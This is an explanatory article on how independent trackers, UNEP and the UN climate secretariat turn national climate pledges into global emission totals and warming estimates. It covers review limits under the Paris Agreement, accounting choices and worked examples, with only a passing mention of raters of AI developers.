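# How independent trackers judge whether climate pledges meet the Paris temperature goal, and how outside raters of AI developers compare

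## Why judging the pledges fell to outside trackers

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty, in December 2015. Its temperature goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country decides what it will do toward that goal and sets this out in a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which it renews every five years. No treaty body rules on whether the pledge is enough.

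Three regular assessments, the trackers, supply much of what the treaty leaves out. They are the Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organisations; the Emissions Gap Report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP); and the synthesis reports of the UN climate secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the treaty. Each adds up the pledges and compares the result with the temperature goal, though some make the comparison more fully than others. At the end of 2026, the pledges fall short of that goal. The Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035. UNEP had published the same figure three weeks earlier, as Al-Monitor reported in *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Companies that develop advanced AI also write their own safety commitments,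 and outside organisations have begun to grade those commitments without a treaty or an agreed number to grade against.

### One goal, many pledges

The *Paris Agreement*, made under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), covers the temperature goal and the pledges in separate articles, and no rule connects them. The goal, in Article 2, is for the planet as a whole. The treaty sets no global emission budget and assigns no country a share of one.

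Article 4 sets out each party's duties, which concern making pledges far more than the size of those pledges. A party must prepare, communicate and maintain a pledge that it "intends to achieve", take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and submit a new one every five years. The article describes the required strength of pledges only in general terms. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances. Developed countries should keep taking the lead with absolute emissions cuts across the whole economy, while developing countries are encouraged to move that way over time.

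The parties never agreed on how to measure "highest possible ambition." A government can submit a modest pledge and meet it in full without breaching any numerical limit in the treaty. If enough governments do so, the world will miss the temperature goal even if every pledge is kept.

The drafters relied on repeated rounds of pledging to strengthen the pledges. *GST in NDCs* (2026), a study for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes the five-year cycle as a "ratchet mechanism" in which governments review their collective progress and then write stronger pledges. The idea of self-written pledges is older than the Paris conference. Writing for IIED, a London research institute, in 2021, a former co-chair of the negotiations recalls that the two co-chairs tabled a decision in Warsaw in 2013 without which the concept would never have become real. This is a participant's account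 and it favours the co-chairs, but it suggests that negotiators did not improvise the system in the last nights in Paris.

The official system requires a judgement of adequacy in one place, and the government that wrote the pledge makes that judgement. Each party must send with its pledge an explanation of how it considers the pledge "fair and ambitious" and how the pledge contributes to the objective of the Convention, according to C2ES (2024), a US climate policy think tank.

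### What the official reviews may examine

Three articles of the treaty provide for some kind of review. The parties decided how each review would work at a conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, and the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* for that session records the decisions.

Under Article 13, each party regularly reports its emissions and its progress toward its pledge, and a team of technical experts reviews the report. Governments nominate most of the experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and each team has two leaders, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The experts check whether the party has followed the reporting guidelines, consider how it is carrying out its pledge, and identify areas for improvement. The party can comment on the team's draft review before the final version goes online.

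Paragraph 149(b) of the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, the rulebook for this process, bars review teams from reviewing the "adequacy or appropriateness" of a party's NDC. (CMA is the UN's abbreviation for the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement.) The rulebook also bars them from reviewing the adequacy of the party's domestic actions or of the support it gives to other countries. The experts may tell a government that its inventory leaves out a source of methane, or that nobody could follow its progress from the figures it sent, but not that its target is too low.

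After the expert review, other governments can question the party under review in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". They may submit written questions, and the party then gives a presentation and takes more questions in an open session. Both steps grew out of older procedures under the Convention, which ran separately for developed and developing countries, as WRI explains in *6.1. Technical Details*. The consideration covers the party's "implementation and achievement" of its pledge, and the party may reply that a question falls outside that scope. It can give this reply when asked whether the pledge itself is strong enough. The secretariat then publishes the questions, the answers, a recording and a procedural summary, but the process produces no finding.

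Even so, by November 2026 the parties had submitted 140 first transparency reports, expert teams had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had gone through the questioning, according to a draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) from the COP31 climate conference.

The global stocktake under Article 14 comes closer to judging the pledges. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress toward the treaty's goals. This compares the pledges with the temperature goal, but only in total. In decision 19/CMA.1, the parties called for outputs that have "no individual Party focus" and do not prescribe policy, and they asked for information "at a collective level". On fairness, the list of inputs refers to whatever parties have written about it in their own pledges. The stocktake can therefore conclude that governments together are doing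 too little, but it cannot list which ones are falling short.

Article 15 provides for a twelve-member compliance committee, which the parties defined as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under decision 20/CMA.1, the committee may not act as an enforcement or dispute settlement mechanism or impose penalties or sanctions. It opens a case on its own initiative when a party has failed to communicate or maintain a pledge, submit a mandatory report, or take part in the questioning by other governments. Even then, paragraph 23 bars it from addressing the content of the pledge, so it cannot pursue a government on the grounds that its emissions would double under its pledge. In the cases it does open, the committee can talk with the party, help it look for finance or technical support, recommend an action plan and issue "findings of fact".

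The parties wrote these limits into three separate decisions at the same session, so they are hardly an oversight. The governments deciding whether to appoint a judge were the ones whose pledges it would have assessed. It is plausible that fewer of them would have joined a treaty with such a judge, but there is no way to test this.

### What a verdict requires

Pledges come in many forms, so anyone outside the treaty who wants to know whether they are enough first has to convert them into one unit, GtCO2e. This unit measures greenhouse gases in billions of tonnes, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. UNEP put the world's 2025 emissions at 58.4 GtCO2e in an announcement that the blog Desdemona Despair reposted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

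Many governments in effect make two pledges: an unconditional one, which they say they will meet by themselves, and a conditional one, which they will meet only if they receive support or other conditions are met. In its November 2025 update to the *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), the UNFCCC secretariat estimated that 113 parties would together emit 32.7 GtCO2e in 2035 under their unconditional pledges alone, and 31.4 GtCO2e if all conditions were met. Both figures exclude emissions and removals from land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF), which countries and models count differently.

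A warming estimate takes more assumptions because it depends on emissions over the whole century, and the newest pledges mostly stop at 2035. Analysts have to assume how emissions will change between a pledge's last target and 2100, which is called the extension. They then feed the whole emission path into a climate emulator, a simple, fast climate model that produces a range of temperatures with probabilities. The Climate Action Tracker uses an emulator called MAGICC for its figures, according to its *What is CAT?*.

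To judge whether a total is too high, trackers compare it with a benchmark pathway, a modelled emission path that meets a stated temperature limit with a stated probability. The emissions gap is the difference in a given year between emissions if countries meet their pledges and emissions on the benchmark pathway. Assuming countries fully meet their conditional pledges, UNEP puts the 2035 gap at 6 GtCO2e for a pathway that stays below 2°C and 16 GtCO2e for one that aims at 1.5°C. The 1.5°C pathway includes an overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before it comes back down. UNEP now regards some overshoot as unavoidable, and warming in its 1.5°C pathway peaks at 1.7–1.8°C.

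Pledges are also only promises, so the trackers compare them with a current-policies scenario, which projects emissions from the policies now in place. In the Climate Action Tracker's 2026 update, this scenario leads to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, 0.1°C more than the targets for 2030 and 2035 would.

Judging a single country, rather than the world total, also requires an estimate of its fair share, the part of the global effort it ought to carry under a stated principle of equity. In Article 2, the parties committed to reflect equity and "common but differentiated responsibilities", but they did not turn either phrase into a formula. A formula based on past emissions will give the same country a different share from one based on present income, so anyone who rates countries has to choose how to calculate the shares.

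### Who writes the assessments, and who pays

Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute run the Climate Action Tracker, which has published since 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement was adopted. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research belonged to the consortium until 2016 and the consultancy Ecofys until 2019. The parties to the agreement never mandated the project, but it does receive government money. Germany has committed about €14.06 million for October 2016 to April 2029, or roughly €1.1 million a year, through its International Climate Initiative, according to the initiative's *Climate Action Tracker* project page. Foundations, including ClimateWorks and the European Climate Foundation, have paid for other parts of the work. NewClimate Institute has no base funding and finances itself through individual projects, according to its *Who we are* page.

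Germany is also one of the 41 countries that the Climate Action Tracker assesses, alongside the EU, so there is a clear conflict of interest. But the project publishes its rating system and a page on each country, so a sceptical reader can check for favouritism. The menu above Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) lists both.

Trackers that are independent of governments can still take positions on policy. In September 2026 Climate Analytics publicly criticized a UNEP report on overshoot for giving little attention to a fossil fuel phase-out, under the headline *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). The Climate Action Tracker's November update combines its projections with five recommended "levers", beginning with a transition away from fossil fuels. Readers can accept the projections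 without accepting the recommendations.

UNEP has issued the Emissions Gap Report every year since 2010, so it too is older than the pledges it now measures. Outside scientists do much of the writing. For the 2025 edition, Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute sat on the steering committee and Takeshi Kuramochi co-led the chapter on the pledges and the progress of the G20 economies, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). IIASA, a research institute in Austria, supplied another committee member and a chapter author, according to its *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Governments have a larger role in the funding than in the writing. According to UNEP, it finances its science through its Environment Fund, to which more than 100 member states contributed in a single year.

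Governments can also comment on the draft. In 2025, after the comment period had closed, the United States asked UNEP to remove US data from the report. UNEP refused, and its head, Inger Andersen, called the request "obviously impossible", Inside Climate News reported in *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. It is harder to know how much governments soften the wording through ordinary comments.

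The parties themselves asked the secretariat for the synthesis report in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement (1/CP.21, paragraph 25), and later told it to update the report every year (1/CMA.3, paragraph 30). The secretariat works for the governments whose pledges it adds up, so the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) presents its information for all the parties "taken together".

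The secretariat's report also depends on governments submitting their pledges on time. The October 2025 edition covered only 64 pledges, from parties with about 30 per cent of global emissions, and the secretariat warned against drawing global conclusions from them. According to Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025), that edition gave no warming estimate, unlike previous ones, because the sample was too small. Two weeks later, with new pledges from 113 parties, the secretariat published a global emissions total for 2035 of 48.9 GtCO2e, including land use, but again gave no temperature estimate.

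Secretariat staff can be blunt about the combined effect of the pledges. In an earlier edition of their report, which covered 168 pledges, they concluded that the pledges were insufficient for either 1.5°C or 2°C, according to the summary in PreventionWeb's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*. The October 2026 edition covered the pledges of 154 countries, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Those pledges would cut global emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if conditional targets are met. The newspaper used UNEP's figure from the week before for the warming this implies.

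| | Climate Action Tracker | Emissions Gap Report | Secretariat's synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warming estimate | Yes | Yes | In earlier editions; none in 2025 |
| Emissions gap | Yes | Yes | None in the November 2025 update; an earlier edition found the pledges too weak for 1.5°C or 2°C |
| Country rating | Yes | No, though it follows the progress of G20 members | No |

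Only the Climate Action Tracker rates individual countries, which the parties forbade their own reviewers to do. Governments and courts have nonetheless come to use the trackers' results.

The three are not fully independent of one another, although the table lists them in separate columns. NewClimate Institute has contributed to the Emissions Gap Report every year since 2014. UNEP's 2026 edition uses data from the Climate Action Tracker's 2025 update, according to a footnote in the tracker's update of the following month. When both put the pledges at 2.6°C, their agreement is some evidence for that figure, but weaker evidence than if the two teams had shared no people or data.

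## From the text of a pledge to a global emission total

To get a global total for 2035, analysts convert more than a hundred pledges into emissions in the same unit and year, estimate whatever the pledges leave out, and add everything up. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the choices behind it are harder. Those choices, the arrival of new pledges and the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement explain why the UN climate secretariat published estimated cuts of 17, 12 and 6 per cent within about a year.

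### Reading the target

An analyst first looks for a quantified target in the pledge. In the secretariat's 2024 edition, 94 per cent of parties had one, according to PreventionWeb. A pledge without one might be for more solar power or less deforestation, and the analyst has to estimate how those measures would affect emissions.

Analysts next check how much of the economy the target covers. The UNFCCC secretariat found that 89 per cent of the 64 parties that filed new pledges between January 2024 and September 2025 set a target for the whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous pledges. If a pledge covers power stations and factories but leaves out farming, analysts add their own projection of farming emissions.

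Greenhouse gases also differ in strength, so analysts weight each one by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, periodically revises these weights. Over a century, a tonne of methane was equivalent to 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its Fourth Assessment Report and 28 in its Fifth. If a country emits 4 million tonnes of methane a year, switching from the old weight to the new one adds 12 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to its calculated annual total, even though its actual emissions haven't changed.

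Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026) reports that the secretariat's 2026 edition drew on 127 pledges from 154 parties. The numbers differ because the European Union and its 27 member states file one pledge together. The number of parties is a poor guide to how much of the world's emissions the pledges cover, because a small island state counts for as much as China.

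### Three invented countries

The simplest target is a cut from a base year. Suppose Country A emitted 500 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2010 and pledges to cut that by 40 per cent by 2035. Its emissions in 2035 should be 500 × 0.6 = 300 million tonnes, or 0.3 GtCO2e. That figure depends on the 2010 inventory. If A's statisticians later find landfill methane they had missed and raise the 2010 figure to 540 million tonnes, the same pledge allows 324 million. The percentage is also a poor guide to how much A still has to cut. If A had already reached 330 million tonnes by 2025, it would need to cut only another 9 per cent in ten years.

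Other governments promise to cut emissions per unit of GDP, as China and India both did in their pledges for 2030. Suppose Country B emitted 1,000 million tonnes in 2020 with an economy of $2 trillion, or half a kilogram per dollar, and pledges to halve that ratio by 2035. An analyst needs a forecast of economic growth over the fifteen years:

2035 emissions = 2020 emissions × (1 − cut in emissions per dollar) × (1 + annual growth)^15

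If B's economy grows by 3 per cent a year, B will emit 1,000 × 0.5 × 1.558 = 779 million tonnes, 22 per cent less than in 2020. If it grows by 5 per cent a year, B will emit 1,000 × 0.5 × 2.079 = 1,039 million tonnes, 4 per cent more than in 2020. B keeps its promise in both cases. Emissions would equal their 2020 level if growth were about 4.7 per cent a year, which is well within the range forecasters might expect of a fast-growing economy.

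A government can also promise a cut below business as usual, which is what it expects the country to emit without new policies. Country C emits 280 million tonnes today. Its government projects 400 million for 2035 and pledges to stay 25 per cent below that. The target is therefore 300 million tonnes, which is 7 per cent more than C emits now.

The strength of C's target depends on its government's projection of business-as-usual emissions. Suppose outside forecasters project 340 million tonnes rather than 400 million. If the pledge fixed the 400 million figure, C may still emit 300 million, only 12 per cent below the outside forecast. If the pledge applies the 25 per cent cut to the latest projection, and that projection is revised to 340 million, the limit falls to 255 million. The analyst therefore has to check which projection the pledge uses. A government that wants an easy target has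 an incentive to project high emissions, and nobody can check the projection later, because emissions without the new policies are never observed.

### Conditions

Suppose C also offers to go 40 per cent below its projection if richer countries help to pay. Analysts now have two figures for C's emissions in 2035, 300 million tonnes unconditionally and 240 million with support. They usually calculate a global total for each case. The conditional total rests on the generous assumption that every country's conditions are met at once.

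The UNFCCC secretariat projected that emissions from the 113 parties that had filed new pledges by November 2025 would be 10 per cent below 2019 levels if they carried out only the unconditional parts, and 14 per cent below if all conditions were met. Its main figure was 12 per cent, an average across the range. No government promised that average, which corresponds roughly to half the conditions being met.

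Some governments pledge a range rather than a single figure, which adds to the spread created by conditions. Even without the conditional parts, the secretariat's estimate for the 113 parties runs from 32.0 to 33.4 GtCO2e.

### Forests and other land

Land can release carbon when people clear or drain it and absorb carbon when forests grow. A government can count this absorption toward its target, and the emissions that target allows depend heavily on whether the base year also includes land.

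Country A's 2010 figure of 500 million tonnes left out its forests. If its 2035 target of 300 million tonnes is a net figure, and its forests absorb 60 million tonnes that year, its power stations, vehicles and farms can emit 360 million tonnes. That is 28 per cent below 2010 rather than 40 per cent. An analyst who missed this would underestimate A's emissions outside the land sector by 60 million tonnes.

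Comparing national totals with global models creates a bigger problem. Governments generally take credit for all the carbon their managed forests absorb. Some of this absorption occurs because higher carbon dioxide levels make trees grow faster, and global models treat much of that effect as natural. Both methods are defensible, but worldwide they differ by several billion tonnes a year. Comparing the sum of government figures directly with a benchmark pathway from the models would make the pledges look better than they are. The secretariat therefore adjusts land-use emissions to match the scenarios the IPCC has assessed.

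The secretariat's update of November 2025 shows how much including land use can change the projected global percentage cut. The update projected 2035 emissions of 49.4 GtCO2e without land use, 7 per cent below 2019, and 48.9 GtCO2e with it, 12 per cent below 2019. The two totals are only 0.5 GtCO2e apart, so most of the difference between the percentages comes from the base year. The percentages imply that 2019 emissions were about 53.1 GtCO2e without land use and 55.6 GtCO2e with it.

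On these figures, land goes from adding about 2.5 GtCO2e in 2019 to removing about 0.5 GtCO2e in 2035. That change of about 3 GtCO2e is nearly half of the projected cut of 6.7 GtCO2e. This is a rough calculation from rounded midpoints, but it is a bit alarming that so much of the cut depends on land. In a thread on UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) called land-use emissions "highly uncertain" and noted that they rise and fall from year to year.

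### Filling in the rest of the world

Many countries have no target for 2035, or had none when the analysts did their calculations. In the November 2025 update, the 113 parties with new pledges accounted for 32.1 of the 49.4 GtCO2e that the secretariat projected, excluding land use. The other 17.3 GtCO2e, about 35 per cent of the total, came from countries with older pledges and from sources that no pledge covers.

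For a country whose last target was for 2030, the secretariat tried assuming either that emissions stay constant after 2030 or that they move toward the country's long-term target. Suppose a country has a target of 200 million tonnes for 2030 and aims for net zero in 2060. Its emissions in 2035 would be 200 million tonnes if they stayed constant and 167 million if they fell in a straight line to zero. Despite this large difference for one country, the secretariat found that the two assumptions gave similar results for the world.

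International aviation and shipping come next. Governments report emissions from international trips, such as a flight from Lagos to London, separately from their national totals. These emissions make up roughly 2 per cent of the world's total, and the secretariat takes its figures for them from illustrative scenarios.

Trade in emission cuts creates a risk of double counting. If A pays for a project that cuts 20 million tonnes in C and counts the cut toward its own target, A's actual emissions will be 20 million tonnes above that target. The global sum is still correct if C adds 20 million tonnes to its own account. If both countries claim the cut, the sum is too low. This could become a large problem, since 72 per cent of the parties in the secretariat's October 2025 report referred to using such transfers.

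Analysts then add up the countries' emissions. The total for the three invented countries in 2035 is between 1.32 and 1.64 GtCO2e. Uncertainty over B's economic growth accounts for 260 million tonnes of the range, and uncertainty over C's foreign support accounts for the remaining 60 million. All three governments meet their pledges at both ends of the range. In November 2025, the secretariat's range for actual global emissions in 2035, including land use, was 45.8 to 52.0 GtCO2e, or 18 to 7 per cent below 2019.

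### Targets weaker than current policies

Suppose that C's existing policies will bring its emissions to 270 million tonnes in 2035, but its unconditional target is 300 million. An analyst who uses the target as the estimate of C's emissions overstates the world total by 30 million tonnes.

The Climate Action Tracker avoids this by using the projection for a country's current policies whenever its 2030 or 2035 target is weaker than that projection. It would therefore add C to the sum at 270 million tonnes.

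Weak targets can make a government look reliable, and they are common enough to matter. According to Rogelj, UNEP's 2026 report found that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track typically have targets "much weaker than where current trends would put emissions".

The substitution seems right for estimating what the world would emit if governments kept their pledges, since a government is unlikely to build extra coal plants just to use up its allowance. But it makes the pledge total depend partly on policy projections, which have errors. When the Climate Action Tracker slightly raised its estimate of warming under current policies in 2026, it attributed the change mostly to updated historical data and refined projections rather than to major new policies. Under the substitution rule, such revisions can also change the pledge total, even if no government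 has changed its pledge.

The rule replaces a target that is too weak to matter, but it keeps a strong target even if the government is doing nothing to reach it. This fits a scenario that assumes governments meet their targets. It also means the pledges can never come out worse than current policies in the tracker's results, however weak the pledges are.

The UNFCCC secretariat describes its global total as an estimate based on all submitted pledges, plus scenarios for the remaining emissions. The description does not mention replacing weak targets with outside forecasts. This fits the secretariat's role, since replacing a government's target would come close to judging the pledge. The secretariat does know that the pledges understate some plans, because in October 2025 it reported that domestic announcements on renewable energy, hydrogen, carbon capture and similar matters would "significantly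 exceed" what the pledges add up to in the same areas.

UNEP publishes a current-policies scenario beside its pledge scenarios so readers can compare the two. Because UNEP also draws on the Climate Action Tracker's data, its pledge totals may include some of the tracker's substituted figures.

### How 17 per cent became 6 per cent

The secretariat's 2024 edition used the latest pledge from each of 195 parties, however old, and so covered 95 per cent of global emissions. Later editions have focused on pledges filed from January 2024 onward. They are more current, but their results depend heavily on which parties filed in time.

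By the cut-off for the October 2025 edition of the UN climate secretariat's synthesis report, 64 parties had submitted new pledges. The secretariat projected that their emissions would fall to 13.0 GtCO2e in 2035, 17 per cent below 2019, with a range of 11 to 24 per cent. Those parties produced about 30 per cent of the world's emissions, so if every other country's emissions had stayed flat, the global total would have fallen by only about 5 per cent.

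The 17 per cent figure also included the pledge the United States had filed under President Biden, which Insurance Journal described at the time as unlikely to be implemented under President Trump. The secretariat estimated a global cut of 10 per cent after modelling the pledges that countries had not yet submitted.

UNEP's report that autumn used the same cut-off date and counted about as many parties, but it covered more than twice the share of emissions. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* gives UNEP's coverage as 60 parties with 63 per cent of global emissions. UNEP included pledges that governments had announced but not yet filed. China and the EU, two of the largest emitters, filed theirs too late for the secretariat's October edition. UNEP found that fully implementing the pledges would cut global emissions in 2035 by 15 per cent compared with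 2019.

In the secretariat's November update, 49 more parties raised the coverage from 30 to 69 per cent. Its table shows a 12 per cent cut both for the 113 parties as a group, excluding land use, and for the whole world, including land use. Excluding land use, the world's cut was 7 per cent. The figures imply that emissions outside the 113 parties would rise by roughly 4 per cent from 2019 to 2035, which makes the global cut smaller.

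In the October 2026 edition, which covered 71 per cent of global emissions, the cut shrank to 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if all conditions are met. Hürriyet Daily News attributes the drop from the previous October's 10 per cent to the secretariat receiving many pledges it previously had to model and taking the United States out of the calculation.

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also removed the US pledges from its totals, as it explains in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The United States emits roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, so a pledge to halve its emissions would cut the world total by about 5 per cent. If analysts drop that pledge and assume flat US emissions instead, nearly all of that cut disappears from their projection. The withdrawal would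 also explain why 41 more parties added only 2 percentage points to the secretariat's coverage.

But some of the drop may come from accounting. If the 6 per cent includes land use, the comparable figure from November 2025 is 12 per cent, and the outlook worsened considerably. If it excludes land use, the comparable figure is 7 per cent, and very little changed. The 6 per cent more likely includes land use, because press accounts of the new edition compare it with the earlier global estimate of 10 per cent and with the 60 per cent cut that the IPCC associates with 1.5°C, but the headline percentage alone is not enough to confirm this.

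The numbers will probably change again. According to the UNFCCC's draft COP31 text, 167 parties had filed new pledges by 18 November 2026, 13 more than the secretariat had counted at the end of August.

### Putting UNEP and PBL on the same footing

UNEP's 2026 assessment found that full implementation of the new pledges, from around two thirds of all countries, would cut emissions by 11–15 per cent by 2035, according to the text reposted by Desdemona Despair. UNEP measured this cut from 2025, while the secretariat measured from 2019. Emissions were higher in 2025, so the same 2035 total appears as a bigger cut, which helps make UNEP's figure look much better than the secretariat's. UNEP changed the base year because its new 1.5°C pathway assumes that stringent action starts in 2025.

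A cut of 11–15 per cent from UNEP's 2025 total of 58.4 GtCO2e, which includes land use, leaves between 49.6 and 52.0 GtCO2e in 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Working back from 2025 at that rate gives about 55.7 GtCO2e for 2019, very close to the 55.6 GtCO2e implied by the secretariat's figures. Measured against 2019, UNEP's 11–15 per cent cut is about 7–11 per cent.

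PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, made a separate estimate in June 2026. *The new NDCs for 2035* projected that global emissions in 2035 would be 8–9 per cent below 2019 levels under the unconditional pledges and 11–12 per cent below with the conditional ones. PBL counted 104 parties with new 2035 targets by the end of March, while the IEA counted more than 130 countries with new pledges at almost the same date. The most likely explanation is that PBL counted the EU once, since adding its 27 members to 104 gives 131.

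| Analysis | New pledges from | Published cut by 2035 | Cut in world emissions against 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat, October 2025 | 64 parties | 17% below 2019, for those parties only | 10%, with missing pledges modelled |
| Secretariat, November 2025 | 113 parties | 12% below 2019 with land use, 7% without | 12% with land use, 7% without |
| PBL, June 2026 | 104 parties | 8–9% below 2019, or 11–12% with conditional pledges | 8–9%, or 11–12% with conditional pledges |
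| UNEP, October 2026 | About two thirds of countries | 11–15% below 2025 | About 7–11% |
| Secretariat, October 2026 | 154 parties | 6% below 2019, or 9% with conditional pledges | 6%, or 9% with conditional pledges |

When they use the same base year, the 2026 estimates of the cut in emissions by 2035 range from 6 to 12 per cent instead of 6 to 15. On a 2019 base of 55.6 GtCO2e, emissions in 2035 would be between about 49 and 52 GtCO2e. The remaining differences are about what one would expect from different cut-off dates and methods. For example, PBL's estimate of somewhat deeper cuts could come from how it treats land use or the American pledge.

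Estimates of past emissions are also revised. UNEP's 2025 report put 2024 emissions at 57.7 GtCO2e, according to Down To Earth. The 2026 report puts 2025 emissions about 0.16 GtCO2e below those of 2024, which implies nearly 58.6 GtCO2e for 2024, almost 0.9 GtCO2e more than the earlier estimate. A revision of that size in the base year changes the percentage cut by about one and a half points, half the difference between the secretariat's conditional and unconditional figures for 2026. Carbon Brief notes that the 2025 figure is provisional too.

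PBL's analysts also looked at the unconditional parts of fourteen new pledges from G20 economies. Eight were in line with a straight path to the country's own net-zero target. To compare the pledges with the temperature goal, the analysts divided the required global cuts among countries in several ways, some based on lowest cost and others on principles of fairness. Only five pledges were consistent with any of the resulting shares for 1.5°C, while almost all were consistent with at least one share for likely staying below 2°C. This test is lenient, because a pledge needs to match the share from only one method to pass.

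## From an emission total to a warming estimate

The pledges imply emissions of roughly 49–52 GtCO2e in 2035, but that total does not correspond to any one temperature. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming in 2100 also depends on emissions in the 65 years after the newest pledges end. Analysts have to assume how emissions will change over those years. After running the climate emulator, they also choose which of the many resulting temperatures to report. Climate science informs the emulator, but it can't predict government policy after 2035.

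### One pledge, three temperatures

Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so anyone can estimate it roughly by hand. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 GtCO2 adds 0.45°C. Suppose the world emits 36 GtCO2 in 2035 and has warmed by 1.6°C by then. That temperature is realistic because, according to the Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* (2026), human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.35°C in 2024, and long-term warming will cross 1.5°C around 2030.

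Warming in 2100 = 1.6 + 0.45 × (GtCO2 emitted from 2035 to 2100 ÷ 1,000)

If emissions stay at 36 GtCO2 a year from 2035 to 2100, the world emits another 36 × 65 = 2,340 GtCO2 and warms by a further 1.05°C, to about 2.65°C. If emissions fall in a straight line to half that level by 2100, they average 27 GtCO2 a year, the total is 1,755 GtCO2 and warming reaches about 2.4°C. If they fall in a straight line to zero in 2070, the total is 630 GtCO2 and warming levels off at about 1.9°C.

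Governments meet the same 2035 pledges in all three cases, but the warming estimates differ by almost 0.8°C because of the assumptions about later decades. The pledges themselves have little direct effect. If they bring emissions down in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 in 2025 to 36 in 2035, they avoid 30 GtCO2 over the decade compared with staying at 42, which lowers warming by slightly more than 0.01°C. A ten-year pledge therefore affects the temperature in 2100 almost entirely by shaping later emissions, and governments have said little about those beyond distant net-zero targets.

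The example leaves out methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases, as well as the air pollution that cools the planet. An analyst can't fix this by putting a total in GtCO2e into the formula. Methane breaks down within about a decade, so steady methane emissions keep the warming they cause roughly level, whereas steady carbon dioxide emissions keep raising the temperature.

The formula is still good enough for rough checks. UNEP finds that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* (2026). The formula gives 0.09°C for five years at 42 GtCO2 a year. Undoing 0.1°C of overshoot would likewise require removing and permanently storing about five years' worth of current carbon dioxide emissions, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

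### Extending a pledge to 2100

The simplest extension holds emissions constant after the last target year. It needs no economic model and assumes no cuts beyond those governments have promised. For a target relative to business as usual, the analyst can instead hold the percentage constant. Country C from the previous section pledged to stay 25 per cent below a projection of 400 million tonnes. If that projection rises to 600 million by 2060, C's emissions rise from 300 to 450 million tonnes under this rule.

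If emissions are assumed to stay constant after 2030, hardly any pledge could pass the test. In *Extending Near-Term Emissions Scenarios to Assess Warming Implications of Paris Agreement NDCs* (2018), Gütschow, Jeffery and colleagues varied global emissions in 2030 from 28 to 80 GtCO2e and extended each case to 2100. With constant emissions, warming ranged from 2.1 to 4.0°C, so even a cut to about half of today's emissions by 2030 would have missed 2°C. In a companion paper, *Measuring Success* (2018), Jeffery, Gütschow and colleagues put the 2030 total needed to approach 2°C under this assumption at close to 20 GtCO2e. They conclude that a failing result is a criticism of the pledges' short time span rather than their strength, which seems right.

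Another option is to assume that emissions keep changing at their recent pace. If they fell by 1 per cent a year before 2030, they go on falling at that rate and gradually level off. The analyst must choose when they level off, and Gütschow and colleagues found that moving that date between 2050 and 2100 changed the estimated warming by 0.3 to 1.6°C, depending on where emissions started.

Economic models offer a rule based on carbon prices. The model first finds the price on emissions that would make an economy meet its pledge. The analyst then decides what happens to the price. Some studies hold it constant to the end of the century. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre let regional prices rise and converge at a speed that depended on income per head, according to WRI's *Why are INDC studies reaching different temperature estimates*. (INDC was the name for pledges before the Paris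 Agreement took effect.)

This approach can represent power stations that last for forty years and technologies that get cheaper. But it is slow, and few governments use a single carbon price, so the price has to stand in for every policy from building codes to subsidies. Its estimates also vary as much as those from simpler methods or more. According to Jeffery and colleagues, the economic models gave medians of 2.7 to 3.5°C for the first pledges.

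The Climate Action Tracker uses a rule called constant quantile extension, which keeps a pledge at the same rank within a large set of model scenarios. For example, if the pledges put Asia's emissions at 20 GtCO2e in 2035, and 60 of 100 scenarios for the region are lower, the analyst takes the 60th-lowest value in every later year. Emissions fall over the century in most scenarios, so they fall in the extension too, perhaps to 17 GtCO2e in 2050 and 9 in 2100.

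Suppose Asian governments strengthen their pledges to 18 GtCO2e in 2035, and only 45 scenarios are lower. The 45th-lowest value might be 14 GtCO2e in 2050 and 4 GtCO2e in 2100. The 2 GtCO2e cut in 2035 would then become a 5 GtCO2e cut by 2100, although no government pledged the additional reductions.

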